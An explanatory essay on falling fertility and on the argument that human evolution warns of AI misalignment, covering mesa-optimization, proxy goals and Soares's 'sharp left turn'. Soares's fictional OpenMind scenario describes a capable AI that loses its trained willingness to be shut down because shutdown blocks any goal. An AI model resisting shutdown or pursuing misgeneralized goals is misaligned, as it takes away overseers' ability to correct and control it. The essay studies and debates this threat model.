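I think there is decent evidence that open people had somewhat fewer children in the late twentieth-century United States. Berg (2014) points out that the relationship seems to have appeared only recently and in wealthy countries, so it is weak evidence of how curiosity affected fertility over most of human history.

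### Educated people don't always have fewer children

In *Education, Gender, and Cohort Fertility in the Nordic Countries* (2019), Marika Jalovaara and colleagues used population registers from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to compare how many children people born since 1940 had over their lives. Highly educated women used to have fewer children than other women, but this difference had disappeared by the youngest groups in every country except Finland.

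Nordic men with more education had more children throughout the period studied, and the least educated men were the most likely to have none. Childlessness has also become most common among the least educated women in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. But the least educated are now a much smaller group, and probably a more disadvantaged one, so their childlessness may have more to do with poor health, unemployment or difficulty finding a partner than with schooling itself.

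The pattern among men also appears outside the Nordic countries. Sear (2016) reported in *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* that American men with higher incomes and more wealth had more children. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women. Even in Iceland, men with more schooling did not have fewer children. After Kong and colleagues accounted for the polygenic score for education, each extra year of school went with 0.011 more children. Men with higher scores nevertheless had fewer children, so schooling and the genetic variants that predict it can have opposite relationships with fertility.

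One likely reason for the sex difference is that education and income make men more attractive as partners, while women still lose more working time when they have children. Fieder found that, of the characteristics studied, only having ever been married explained more than a small part of the variation in fertility.

In the United States, the relationship between women's education and the number of children they have has become U-shaped, according to Moshe Hazan and Hosny Zoabi's *Do Highly Educated Women Choose Smaller Families?* (2015). Women with advanced degrees had more children than women with a moderate amount of education, and worked longer hours. Hazan and Zoabi argue that highly paid women can buy more childcare and help with housework. If childcare costs $20 an hour, a woman who earns $60 an hour can pay for three hours of care with each hour of work, whereas a woman who earns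 $20 can pay for only one.

Their figures cover births in the 2000s and early 2010s, so they measure the fertility of women of different ages in that period, not the completed families of one generation. They still show that long study doesn't have to lead to small families. Money and the price of childcare can change the link between education and family size, which is a problem for any theory that relies on educated people simply losing interest in children.

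### World fertility in 2026

Fertility has recently fallen fastest in places that the older explanations would not have predicted. The Honest Broker (2025) quotes figures from the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of 1.06 births per woman in Colombia, 1.44 in Iran and 1.48 in Turkey. All three rates are lower than that of the United States, which is much richer and has more graduates. Fertility in Mexico City, Bogotá and Santiago is lower than in Tokyo, according to Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

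Annual figures like these can understate how many children women will eventually have. They add up the birth rates of women of every age in a single year, so they fall when women postpone having children. If the average age at childbirth rises by a tenth of a year every year, the annual figure will be about 10% below the number of children women have over their lives. But adjusting Colombia's 1.06 for a delay of that size would raise it only to about 1.18, still far below replacement.

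Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* puts the global fertility rate at about 2.25 births per woman in 2023. In August 2026, Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put it at no more than 2.19, against a replacement level of about 2.20. The difference between 2.19 and 2.20 is much smaller than the uncertainty about either number, because many countries don't register all births. Humanity is therefore probably just below replacement, but nobody can say exactly when it fell below. Fernández-Villaverde has suggested 2023.

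The world's population will keep growing for some time because so many people are young. If each woman has two children, a country with twice as many people in their twenties as in their seventies will have far more births than deaths for decades. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak in 2056. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak about three decades later, in the 2080s, at 10.3 billion people. This is partly because the UN assumes that fertility will stabilize or rise a little in many of the countries where it is now very low.

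The number of copies of human genes will probably keep reaching new highs for at least another 30 years, although people may already be having too few children to maintain those numbers.

#### Is schooling responsible?

More schooling alone can't explain such low fertility. Suppose that women who finished secondary school have two children on average, and women who didn't have four. If the proportion who finish rises from half to all, average fertility falls from three to two, but it can fall further only if educated women have fewer children. The recent decline in many countries also came disproportionately from women with less education, the opposite of what schooling alone would produce.

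Schooling could still have indirect effects. As Boyd and Richerson argued, people may imitate educated and successful people without being educated themselves. A woman who left school at 15 can see small families on television, and she may want her own children to go to university.

Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, found that countries where fertility began to fall later went through the decline much faster, and that by the late twentieth century countries were starting the decline at very different income levels. This pattern fits the spread of ideas and contraceptives across borders better than it fits each country slowly becoming rich enough to want fewer children.

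Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick tried to separate worldwide from national causes by dividing fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950 into a common component and a separate trend for each place. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, the common component peaked in 1978, and the current decline comes from the separate trends. These are negative in 219 of the 236 places, and none is levelling off. But nearly all the separate trends point the same way, so they may still share a cause that reached different countries at different times.

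They conclude that none of the usual explanations accounts for the pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it hard to raise a third child and easy to have none. Because people can only have whole numbers of children, small changes in how they live can then have a large effect on the average number of children.

Suppose that out of 100 women, 10 have no children, 10 have one, 35 have two and 45 have three. They average 2.15 children, slightly above replacement in a rich country. Now suppose that ten of the women with three children have two instead, and ten of those with two have none. The average falls to 1.85, even though the other 80 women have as many children as before.

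This shows how fertility could fall below replacement without most people wanting radically different lives. But the conjecture is hard to test because "modernity" covers schools, cities, contraception, careers and much else. If it is right, science and technology could easily have contributed to the decline, but curiosity as a personality trait is less likely to have done so.

### Will large families take over?

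Some researchers think that natural selection will eventually push fertility back up. People from large families make up a disproportionate share of each generation, so if they also tend to have large families, the average should rise. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019), Jason Collins and Lionel Page projected population with a model in which children partly inherit their parents' fertility. The UN had assumed that fertility in rich countries would settle at a constant level. Collins and Page's model produced rising fertility and a larger world population than the UN expected.

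The speed depends on how strongly family size runs in families. Consider 100 women, of whom 20 have no children, 20 have one, 40 have two and 20 have three. They have 160 children, an average of 1.6 each. But the average child comes from a larger family than that, because mothers of three contribute three children each and childless women contribute none. Seen from the children's side, the average family size is

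(20 × 1 + 80 × 2 + 60 × 3) / 160 = 2.25

which is 0.65 more than the average woman had.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found a correlation of 0.1 between the relative family sizes of British parents and their children. If people pass on a tenth of the difference in family size, fertility rises by 0.065 children per generation. At that rate, fertility would take about eight generations to rise from 1.6 to the replacement level of 2.1, or roughly 240 years if a generation is 30 years.

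Meanwhile, the first new generation would be 76% (1.6 / 2.1) the size of its parents' generation, and the next would be 79% the size of the first. By the time fertility reached replacement, a generation would be about a third the size of the starting one. If the correlation were 0.2, the recovery would take about four generations, or 120 years, and the total decline in generation size would be about half.

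The disagreement is over these calculations' assumption that nothing else changes. Children may inherit a liking for babies, or a religion that encourages large families, but whether this leads them to have three children depends on housing, work and contraception. World fertility has fallen from about 5 births per woman in 1950 to just over 2, even though having many children ran in families for at least part of that time. So far, any upward effect of inheritance has been much weaker than whatever is lowering fertility.

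Hugh-Jones and Edwards cite evidence that supports Collins and Page. In a study of Swedish twins, the genetic influences on people's number of children were the same as those on their number of grandchildren. If the relevant genes had changed between generations, selection in one generation might have had little effect on the next. But the result covers only two generations in one wealthy country. It might not hold if, for example, people a century from now could have children without pregnancy.

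*Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014), by Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist, models the effect of cultural inheritance on fertility. People adopt lifestyles partly from their parents and partly from others, and these lifestyles affect how many children they have. If only one new low-fertility lifestyle appears, people who resist it have more children, who tend to resist it too, and fertility recovers. But if new lifestyles keep appearing, low fertility can persist. A religious upbringing, for example, may lead someone to resist one reason for having a small family but not the next.

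A small community with very high fertility could raise the average sooner. Suppose that 1% of a population belongs to a group that multiplies by 2.5 each generation, while everyone else multiplies by 0.75. If all the children stay in the group, it becomes the majority in four generations. If 60% leave and adopt the majority's way of life, the group multiplies by only 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so it stays the same size and its share grows only because the rest of the population shrinks. Those who leave slow that shrinkage by joining the rest.

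The historical record gives little reason to expect a quick recovery in birth rates. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears assess the prospects using the number of children women have over their lives as well as annual figures. In their book *After the Spike* (2025), they point out that no country where that lifetime number fell below 1.9 has since returned to replacement. But most of those declines happened within the last two or three generations, too recently to rule out a recovery that takes eight.

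## How human evolution became an argument about AI, 2007 to 2022

The argument that human evolution is a warning about AI began with what people want, and birth rates came into it later. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. The title summarizes Tooby and Cosmides's view that people carry out adaptations that evolved under past conditions. Yudkowsky's example was the taste for sugar and fat, which led people to the scarcest and most important foods fifty thousand years ago and now leads them to ice cream. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste tracked fitness itself, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

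In another essay that year, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why people don't simply want fitness. A creature that did would not need separate drives. It would eat because it knew starving animals don't reproduce, and explore because it knew ancestors who explored had left more descendants.

One obstacle to evolving a desire for fitness itself is that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. A creature that tried to maximize it without understanding, say, why returning favours is useful would do badly. The other obstacle is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what already felt rewarding. To make them want fitness instead, selection would have had to rebuild their motives all at once, but it works by small changes.

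Yudkowsky was glad of this outcome because he did not want to live among people obsessed with copying their genes. The comparison with AI is uncomfortable because people now have evolution's role in shaping AI, and an AI could be equally glad not to want what they intended it to want.

### Optimizers inside optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) turned the comparison into a general account of machine learning. Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well on some measure, which the paper calls the base objective. The trained network may itself search through possible plans and choose the one that scores best on its own measure, the mesa-objective. (*Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*.) A bottle cap is designed to keep water in, but it isn't an optimizer in this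 sense because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

There are therefore two choices, one inside the other:

chosen network = the one whose behaviour scores highest on the base objective

network's behaviour = the behaviour that scores highest on the mesa-objective

The base objective appears only in the first line, and once training stops, only the second line determines what the network does. If the two objectives agreed in training but disagree elsewhere, the network will skilfully pursue the wrong one. The paper's example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. The CoinRun experiment later produced this kind of failure in a trained agent.

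Human evolution is the paper's example from outside computing. Natural selection corresponds to the first line and the human brain to the second. People care little about how common their gene variants are, so they can make plans that do very badly by that standard, such as deciding not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues also explained why such a mismatch might be likely. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, a calculation that pain makes unnecessary. The child would also need an inborn idea of DNA, because nothing early humans could see or touch would have revealed that DNA exists.

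The paper relies little on the comparison. A footnote presents it as an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny, and to some extent as an existence proof. One case is enough to prove that a mismatch can happen, but not to estimate how often to expect one.

### The argument of 2022

In 2022 Yudkowsky and his colleague Soares put much more weight on the human case. Yudkowsky did so in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and Soares in his essay on the central alignment problem. Their argument from evolution has four premises and a conclusion:

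1. Selection favoured human traits only for their effect on fitness.
2. It produced drives that tracked fitness in ancestral conditions, but no desire for fitness itself.
3. General learning then took people as far as the Moon, without any further selection for rocket engineers.
4. The drives did not come to aim at fitness, even after people understood what fitness was.
5. An AI's abilities may likewise extend to conditions where its trained goals do not.

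The first premise is close enough to true. Chance also changes which genes are common, and some traits are by-products, but no other process was selecting human traits for a different purpose. The second premise is the standard view of drives in evolutionary psychology, and the simulated worm-eaters show why selection might favour such drives in creatures with limited minds.

The third premise is Wallace's puzzle, from which he inferred that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* starts from a similar observation, that human brains can do astrophysics although selection never favoured astrophysicists. It concludes instead that general intelligence is very powerful and that an AI with it would soon outperform people. The premise leaves out how long humans took to develop astrophysics and how much accumulated knowledge they needed.

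The fourth premise is a claim about motives that few people would seriously dispute. As Symons noted, men do not compete to donate sperm.

Yudkowsky knew that this conclusion rested on a single case. He argued that it is the only known case of an optimizing process producing a general intelligence, and that people who prefer other evidence are looking at examples in which this never happened. That is a reason to take the case seriously, but we can't tell from one case which of its features mattered. In the comments on Soares's later essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that evolution and AI training work too differently for the comparison to be informative. To argue from one case that the same outcome should be expected again, Yudkowsky and Soares needed a reason why abilities should generalize more easily than goals.

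### Why beliefs improve and goals don't

Their reason is that, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back" at a wrong belief but not at a goal that fits only the training.

In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and there is no other way to turn it on. One agent wants light and another wants to press the button. Both press it as often as they can, so a trainer who rewards light can't tell them apart.

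Now suppose someone disconnects the button. Both agents expect the lamp to light and find out they were wrong. If they learn well, they will soon have the same accurate beliefs about the wiring. The first agent will then look for another switch, while the second will keep pressing the button. The second agent isn't making a mistake that more experience could correct, because it never wanted light.

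Human learning followed the same pattern. People find out when they make practical mistakes. A hunter who digs in the wrong place catches no armadillo, and an engineer who miscalculates a rocket's fuel loses the rocket. But a couple who want two children and have two get no sign that anything is wrong, even if having more would have increased their genetic fitness.

Yudkowsky adds that the methods of accurate thinking share a simple core, so very different problems all push a learner towards it. Soares compares this to arithmetic, which works the same way whether one is dividing apples or counting people. He pictures good thinking as a well that learners slide into from many directions, and the well has the same shape whatever the learner is trying to achieve. Neither sees a comparable well that would draw an AI towards the goals its developers intended.

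People can also correct their beliefs without experiments. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that mathematicians built their whole subject without proof-checking software, because they could judge whether ideas fitted together. He sees some truth in the objection that fields with few clear tests, such as economics and moral philosophy, have made little progress. If so, the asymmetry is strongest in engineering and the natural sciences, where failures are hard to overlook.

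Selection also corrects goals to some extent. People with no interest in sex left few descendants, and selection still acts on what people want. Shoshannah Tekofsky, commenting on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, argued that contraception has created a new selection pressure for wanting children for their own sake. She expected this change to take only a few generations, but the earlier calculation suggests that it would take about eight just to return to replacement fertility. A failed hunt, by comparison, corrects a belief within a day. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, added that an AI might never go through the extra selection that could eventually correct people's goals.

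The asymmetry is therefore better described as a difference in how quickly beliefs and goals are corrected and in what corrects them. The world exposes false beliefs, but goals change only when some process keeps rewarding the right behaviour in the new conditions. Developers can supply such a process for any difference in conditions they think of, as they did by scattering a few coins around CoinRun, but not for one nobody has noticed.

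### The sharp left turn

Soares used the phrase "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI begins to work very well far outside its training conditions and its alignment fails to keep up. He illustrated it with an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose researchers train an AI in video games and simulations to pursue objectives they describe in English. They train it to let certain characters remove it from a game, so that it will accept being shut down. When they also stop it from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and find that it answers moral questions as well as any others, they conclude that alignment was easy.

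Then the AI becomes much more capable. It keeps some of what the researchers taught it, such as not persuading itself that bad outcomes are unlikely, because that helps with any task. But it loses its willingness to be shut down. An AI that has been switched off can't achieve much, so whatever it is trying to do, better reasoning will give it a reason to avoid shutdown, which works against its earlier training.

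Soares does not think this requires an AI that rewrites its own code. Humans never did that, but with machines they now fly faster and higher than any other animal, and carry more.

OpenMind is fictional, and Soares was making a prediction. He said in advance that an AI's success at answering moral questions would not reassure him much. He pointed out that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make a more intelligent chimpanzee more likely to give up hunger and eat only for the sake of fitness. He acknowledged that people who doubted him in 2022 would probably keep doubting him until it was too late. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without such a turn, though he couldn't specify the levels. This makes the prediction hard to test before the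 event, so its credibility rests largely on the asymmetry.

### Curiosity appears twice

Curiosity is part of the learning in the third premise. Byrnes describes that learning as a loop in which people come up with ideas, keep the ones that hold up, and build on them. Through this loop, humans caused their own distribution shift, changing the conditions they live in by inventing things like ice cream and hormonal contraception. When other animals' drives stop working, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate or a new predator.

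Curiosity is also one of the drives in the fourth premise. *Thou Art Godshatter* says people "learn for the love of learning", whether or not it leads to children. Byrnes gives the example of an attraction to novelty that once got people to explore their surroundings and now keeps some of them indoors, exploring video game worlds. So curiosity helps create new ways to spend a life and makes some of them more appealing than raising another child.

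Curiosity plainly contributed to science, but the evidence that it leads people to have fewer children is weaker.

An AI might not need the drive. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares distinguishes between the inherited drive, the enjoyment of discovery that people value for its own sake, and the useful habit of investigating things. A capable AI needs the habit, which it could get by calculating the value of information, as in the example of the two valleys. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how this might work for discoveries that nobody can foresee. An AI could learn from past cases that a strange squawk in the bathroom is always worth investigating, but that a discoloured patch of ground is worth investigating only when looking takes little effort.

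A commenter on Soares's essay doubted that an AI would get that far without a curiosity drive, since it has to become capable before it can plan its investigations so well. In simulations by Sorg and colleagues, a novelty reward helped only agents that could plan no more than a few steps ahead, which suggests that the commenter is right about early stages and Soares about later ones. This disagreement does not affect the fifth step of the argument, which requires only that an AI learn widely, whether from curiosity or for some other reason.

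### Soares's two claims

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares distinguished two claims that he thought people were conflating. The more modest claim is that humans don't try to maximize fitness and regularly trade it off against other things.

Soares tests it by imagining that someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at guiding you to safe places with plenty of food. If this makes you less attractive to partners, they will adjust something else to compensate. A fitness maximizer would accept, but Soares would refuse, and he expects that you would too. Few people would agree to die so that something could use their atoms to spread their genes as efficiently as possible.

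Tekofsky objected even to this modest claim. She knew people, mostly women, who made all their major decisions with their future children in mind and preferred fewer children with better prospects. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, replied that a real maximizer would at least be tempted to raise many poor children with few options, if that produced more descendants. In Uppsala, having more children did produce more descendants. Ben Pace suggested that a woman could have 50 to 100 children if other women carried her eggs, and Tekofsky answered that the public backlash might harm the woman and her children. But Tekofsky described the people she had in mind as a small minority, so the modest claim still holds for nearly everyone. She also came to think that the disagreement was partly about what counts as an optimizer.

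The stronger claim is that the future would not be very good if an AI valued good outcomes only in the way that humans value fitness. Soares considered this claim more debatable. He supported it by arguing that the best option by any standard tends to be extreme, and that similar standards differ most at the extremes.

Suppose someone scores a way of life by its enjoyment plus half a point per child. A life with 4 points of enjoyment and two children scores 5, and one with 8 points and five children scores 10.5, so this person has five children. Then a new option appears, with 12 points of enjoyment and no children. It scores 12, so the person chooses it and has no children, despite caring about them as much as before. If each child counted for a full point, the life with five children would score 13, and the person would choose it until a childless life with 14 points of enjoyment became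 available.

This example assumes that nobody ever gets enough of anything. Suppose instead that an AI's satisfaction from each goal grows with the square root of the resources it spends on that goal, and that it gives human welfare a tenth of the weight of everything else. It would then spend about 1% of its resources on human welfare. If the AI controlled a galaxy, that 1% would be vastly more than humanity has now, so a small weight doesn't guarantee a poor future.

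But the AI might also care about a distorted version of human welfare. Soares observes that parents would still love children who gave up their genomes, for instance by moving their minds into computers. *A lot of people want kids*, also from the book's supplement, argues more generally that people like children and families but do not especially like propagating DNA. Selection left people with a real and often intense concern for something close to fitness. An AI's 1% might similarly go to something that resembled human welfare during training but was worth little to actual humans. The stronger claim depends on the size of that distortion, and the human case doesn't provide an estimate.

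### Would the argument work if births were high?

If couples today raised eight children each because they adored babies, the first two premises would be unaffected, since they concern the past. The third would also stand, because large families don't prevent people from building rockets. The fourth would stand because these couples would want babies rather than copies of their genes, and many would presumably accept a treatment that gave their children longer lives by replacing their DNA with something else. Soares's modest claim would hold for the same reason.

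There would be no evidence that the mismatch does any harm. An AI like these couples would want something slightly different from what its developers intended but would still produce the result they intended. The human case serves as a warning only if people pursued their own goals successfully and did badly by the standard of fitness. That is why Hubinger and colleagues mention childlessness, and why Yudkowsky and Soares mention contraception.

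This part of the argument requires only that people have far fewer children than they could raise, which was surely true of most American couples even at the peak of the baby boom. Births don't have to fall below replacement, so the fertility figures of 2026 make the argument more vivid without changing its logic.

Yudkowsky also makes a claim about timing. According to MIRI's list, the link between human behaviour and fitness survived farming and broke late, during a burst of technology that included contraception. He expects an AI's alignment to fail in a similar rush. The history of births supports him on farming, but it fits less well with contraception as the turning point, because births in France fell long before the pill. The human population still kept growing, and from 2023 critics of the argument cited that growth to claim that nothing had broken.

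## The reply that humans are an evolutionary success, and the answers to it, from 2023

In October 2023 Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that Soares was criticizing one detail of evolution's design and ignoring the score. Cannell set the score of a typical great ape species at 1 and put humans above 10,000. Population figures support him, since every other great ape species has fewer than 830,000 members in the wild and humans therefore outnumber each by more than 10,000 to one.

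His standard for failure is extinction or something close to it. People who worry about AI fear that it will kill everyone, so he thinks the equivalent failure for evolution would be a species that became so clever that it stopped breeding. He would count even a few million surviving humans as a partial success.

Cannell also thinks people have several overlapping motives for having children, so when one fails in some people, others still work. He mentions the old nobility's obsession with bloodlines, and says he was about to have a planned child himself, for reasons he couldn't fully put into words. He expects that if the other motives failed too often, the genes of people who deliberately seek descendants would spread.

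Our own survival is biased evidence, because an extinct species could not discuss the question. Cannell therefore looked for evidence from other species. He argued that if intelligence usually stopped a species from breeding, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant cities whose builders had stopped having young, and we don't.

A commenter replied that the missing ruins have three possible explanations. Such failures may be rare, intelligent species may be rare, or intelligent species may leave biology behind so quickly that the first is also the last. The commenter favoured a combination of the second and third, either of which would weaken Cannell's argument. If no earlier species built cities, none could have failed in the way he describes, and humans are the only case, as they were for Yudkowsky and Soares.

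### A gene that wins while its species shrinks

Cannell's most persistent critic, a commenter who writes as TekhneMakre, came up with the example of a gene that spreads because it helps its carriers, even though every copy harms the whole species. Some invented numbers show how this works.

Let *p* be the share of the population that carries the gene. Everyone's growth factor falls as the gene spreads, but carriers always have 5% more offspring than non-carriers:

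non-carriers multiply by 1.05 − 0.15*p*

carriers multiply by 1.05 × (1.05 − 0.15*p*)

| Share carrying the gene | Non-carriers multiply by | Carriers multiply by | Population multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.049 | 1.101 | 1.049 |
| 50% | 0.975 | 1.024 | 0.999 |
| 99% | 0.902 | 0.947 | 0.946 |
| 100% | – | 0.945 | 0.945 |

The gene takes about 94 generations to spread from 1% to half of the population, and another 94 to reach 99%. The population stops growing when about half of its members carry the gene. Once everyone carries it, the population shrinks by 5.5% a generation and halves about every 12 generations. Without the gene, the population would have kept growing by 5% a generation.

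Because carriers always do 5% better than non-carriers, the gene keeps spreading even after its carriers have stopped replacing themselves. Ordinary selection is enough to ruin the species in this example, even though intelligence hasn't led anyone to stop breeding. We therefore can't treat a large population as evidence that selection has succeeded, because selection doesn't necessarily favor large populations.

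Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups. Suppose two isolated valleys each have 1,000 people, and everyone in one of them carries the gene. After 20 generations at the rates above, that valley has about 320 people and the other has about 2,650. The share of people across both valleys who carry the gene has fallen from 50% to 11%.

This works only while the valleys stay isolated. If one carrier moves to the growing valley, that person's descendants will tend to outbreed their neighbours, and the gene can spread there too. TekhneMakre answered that selection within species is far stronger than selection between large groups. Cannell pointed to the body's defences against viruses and against stretches of DNA that copy themselves at its expense. But those defences protect individuals, who are born and die much more often than tribes or species do. There is also no other human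 species left to replace ours if it shrinks.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to curiosity. If a curious person invents a better fishing net and the whole valley copies it, neighbours who would never have invented anything can feed just as many extra children. The net adds copies of everyone's genes without increasing the inventor's share. Selection could favour curiosity for benefits that the curious kept to themselves, such as finding food first, or for benefits to their band before other bands caught up. It could hardly have favoured curiosity for the worldwide growth that followed, because by then everyone shared the benefits.

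### Was population growth a side effect of power?

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued their argument in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell summarized his case in two lines, which in words are:

today's world = the earlier world, reshaped by people pursuing what they want

today's world scores very high on genetic fitness

People have spent about 10,000 years changing the world to suit themselves, and human genes have become vastly more numerous. Cannell concluded that any mismatch between what people want and what increases fitness must have done little harm.

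TekhneMakre thought this gave human motives too much credit. Technology brings power, which is useful for almost any goal. AI researchers call power instrumentally convergent, meaning that agents with very different final goals will all pursue it. A species that cared only about building monuments would still want more food, better tools and protection from disease, and its numbers might grow as a result. TekhneMakre argued that to learn what people want for its own sake, we should look at what they do when they no longer need to seek power.

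The objection is partly right, since farmers' children worked in the fields and parents wanted children partly for their labor. But before 1800, larger harvests led to larger populations because parents fed the additional children, and a species with no attachment to its young would have used the surplus for something else.

Rich countries today come closer to the test TekhneMakre had in mind. Children there are expensive and rarely earn their keep, and reliable contraception makes them optional. Most women still have at least one, so people seem to want children for their own sake, but far fewer than farming families had. We couldn't have learned this from the growth of the human population, because most of that growth happened while children were useful and hard to avoid.

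### Unused sperm banks

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the common argument that humans don't care about spreading their genes. According to that argument, if they did care, people in a time this rich would have fifty-child families rather than pampered dogs and elegant sitting rooms.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like Symons, they point to sperm banks, adding that the banks have to pay donors. Most tyrants had the power to father thousands of children and didn't try. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, mentions a Dutch man who may have 1,000 biological children through sperm donation. No ordinary family could have that many, yet few men are interested in donating.

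However, sperm donation mainly increases a man's share of the gene pool. If 100 women each want one child from a donor, they will have 100 children whether one man volunteers or 10,000 do. One donor can greatly increase his share by reducing other men's, but if all men volunteered, the average man would gain almost nothing. The absence of a queue to donate is therefore strong evidence that men don't try to maximize their share, but it doesn't show that the human population could be much larger.

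We need to know how many children families could raise. Almost no couple could raise fifty, but some couples in early twentieth-century Uppsala raised eight, and they had more grandchildren than couples with small families. The typical couple in a rich country falls far short even of eight.

Cannell replied in the dialogue that individual failures prove nothing, since in many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce. TekhneMakre answered that the question is whether these individuals would have reproduced more if they had been trying. A stag that loses every fight has tried to reproduce and failed, while a couple who use contraception for 20 years haven't been trying. Cannell thought the distinction didn't matter, because a choice not to breed and an early death are both just failures of some part of the organism.

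Cannell is right about how to calculate a fitness score. But Soares's modest claim was about what people are trying to do, and that claim depends on the difference between the stag and the couple.

Cannell also pointed out that some people go to extremes to have children, including men who donated sperm without payment, others who committed crimes to father children through sperm donation, and Elon Musk, who has many children. TekhneMakre accepted the most prolific donors as examples, and probably women who choose to have a dozen children, but not Musk, because he could have had far more by donating sperm. Both agreed that people vary a great deal, but they disagreed about how common the extreme cases are. TekhneMakre's "very few" seems closer to the truth.

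### Healthy children without DNA

Even people who badly want children may not want copies of their genes. In a thought experiment in the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every illness and extends their healthy life considerably, without changing their personality or causing harmful side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some parents to hold out at first. But if the treatment proved safe and cheap, they think it would eventually become almost universal and parents would be thrilled. The number of copies of human DNA would then fall towards zero, even as families flourished.

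Cannell answers this kind of case by arguing that the information in DNA matters, not the molecule. If the new machinery stored the same inherited information and children passed it on, the genes would survive in another material, as a novel survives a move from paper to a hard drive. If it stored no inherited information, the genes would be gone. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say which they mean, and they could reply that most parents wouldn't ask. But some would, since many couples go through expensive fertility treatment to have a child who is genetically theirs before they consider adoption. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a few people may truly care about their genes, but suspect that others only enjoy outdoing their rivals and would start counting DNA-free children instead.

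Steven Byrnes made a related point in the comments on Cannell's essay. The history of life fits the idea that selection rewards only copies in literal DNA, but it fits equally well if copies in accurate computer simulations, or in any material that works like DNA, also count. Every organism so far scores the same by each of these standards, and the scores will differ only when somebody has a child without DNA. An agent that has seen only red doors is in a similar position when it meets a blue one. We can't tell from the past which standard is the true one, so we can't say whether the parents in the thought experiment would be failing by it.

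In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's wider argument proves too much. If we can infer little about what a mind will want later from the conditions that shaped it, he argues, we should fear our own descendants as much as AI, since culture will change them too. A commenter replied that deliberate changes differ from random ones. An engineer can redesign a car engine and keep it running, but random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. The parents in the thought experiment resemble the engineer because they keep what they love about their children, but evolution had no way to make them keep the DNA.

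### Does selection favour whatever lasts?

Grace goes further than Cannell in separating success from genes. She takes natural selection in the broadest sense, as favouring anything that tends to come into existence and stay there, so on her view people were selected for existing. Genes that promote survival and breeding do well by this standard, but so do memorable ideas, easily copied tools, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains.

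She thinks humans may be doing astonishingly well by that standard. They might spread to other stars and last an extremely long time, which very few kinds of thing could do. She finds it surprising that urges suited to life 200,000 years ago still point towards such a narrow target. She doesn't claim that people are trying as hard as they could, and she sees a large chance that they will wreck their prospects.

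Her critics replied that this is not the process that shaped human bodies and minds. The equations of population genetics describe the relative success of competing variants. They contain no term that favors a species for lasting, and a gene can spread even while its species shrinks. A standard this broad is also very hard to fail. One reader pointed out that the universe will probably end up cold and uniform and stay that way, so any process could be described as heading towards something that persists.

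TekhneMakre's point about power also applies to Grace's argument. Survival and expansion help with almost any long-term goal, so a species could spread across the galaxy whatever its goals were. Humans may turn out to be a great success in Grace's sense, but so could a hostile AI that survived for billions of years without doing anything its developers had hoped for.

A commenter on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* made a version of the argument that doesn't need the broad definition. If humans used their intelligence to colonize the galaxy, they would multiply their genes far more than any other animal could. That would be a success by number of copies, but it hasn't happened, and the commenter thought it probably wouldn't.

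### Fitness as a measurement

Kaj Sotala questions whether fitness was ever the target. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 moths. Of these, 36 have two copies of a pale gene variant, 48 have one pale and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second, and half of the third. Each parent contributes 100 egg or sperm cells.

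The pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45. The dark variant goes from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths and never aimed at either number, but the two fitnesses measure how strongly that preference favoured the pale variant.

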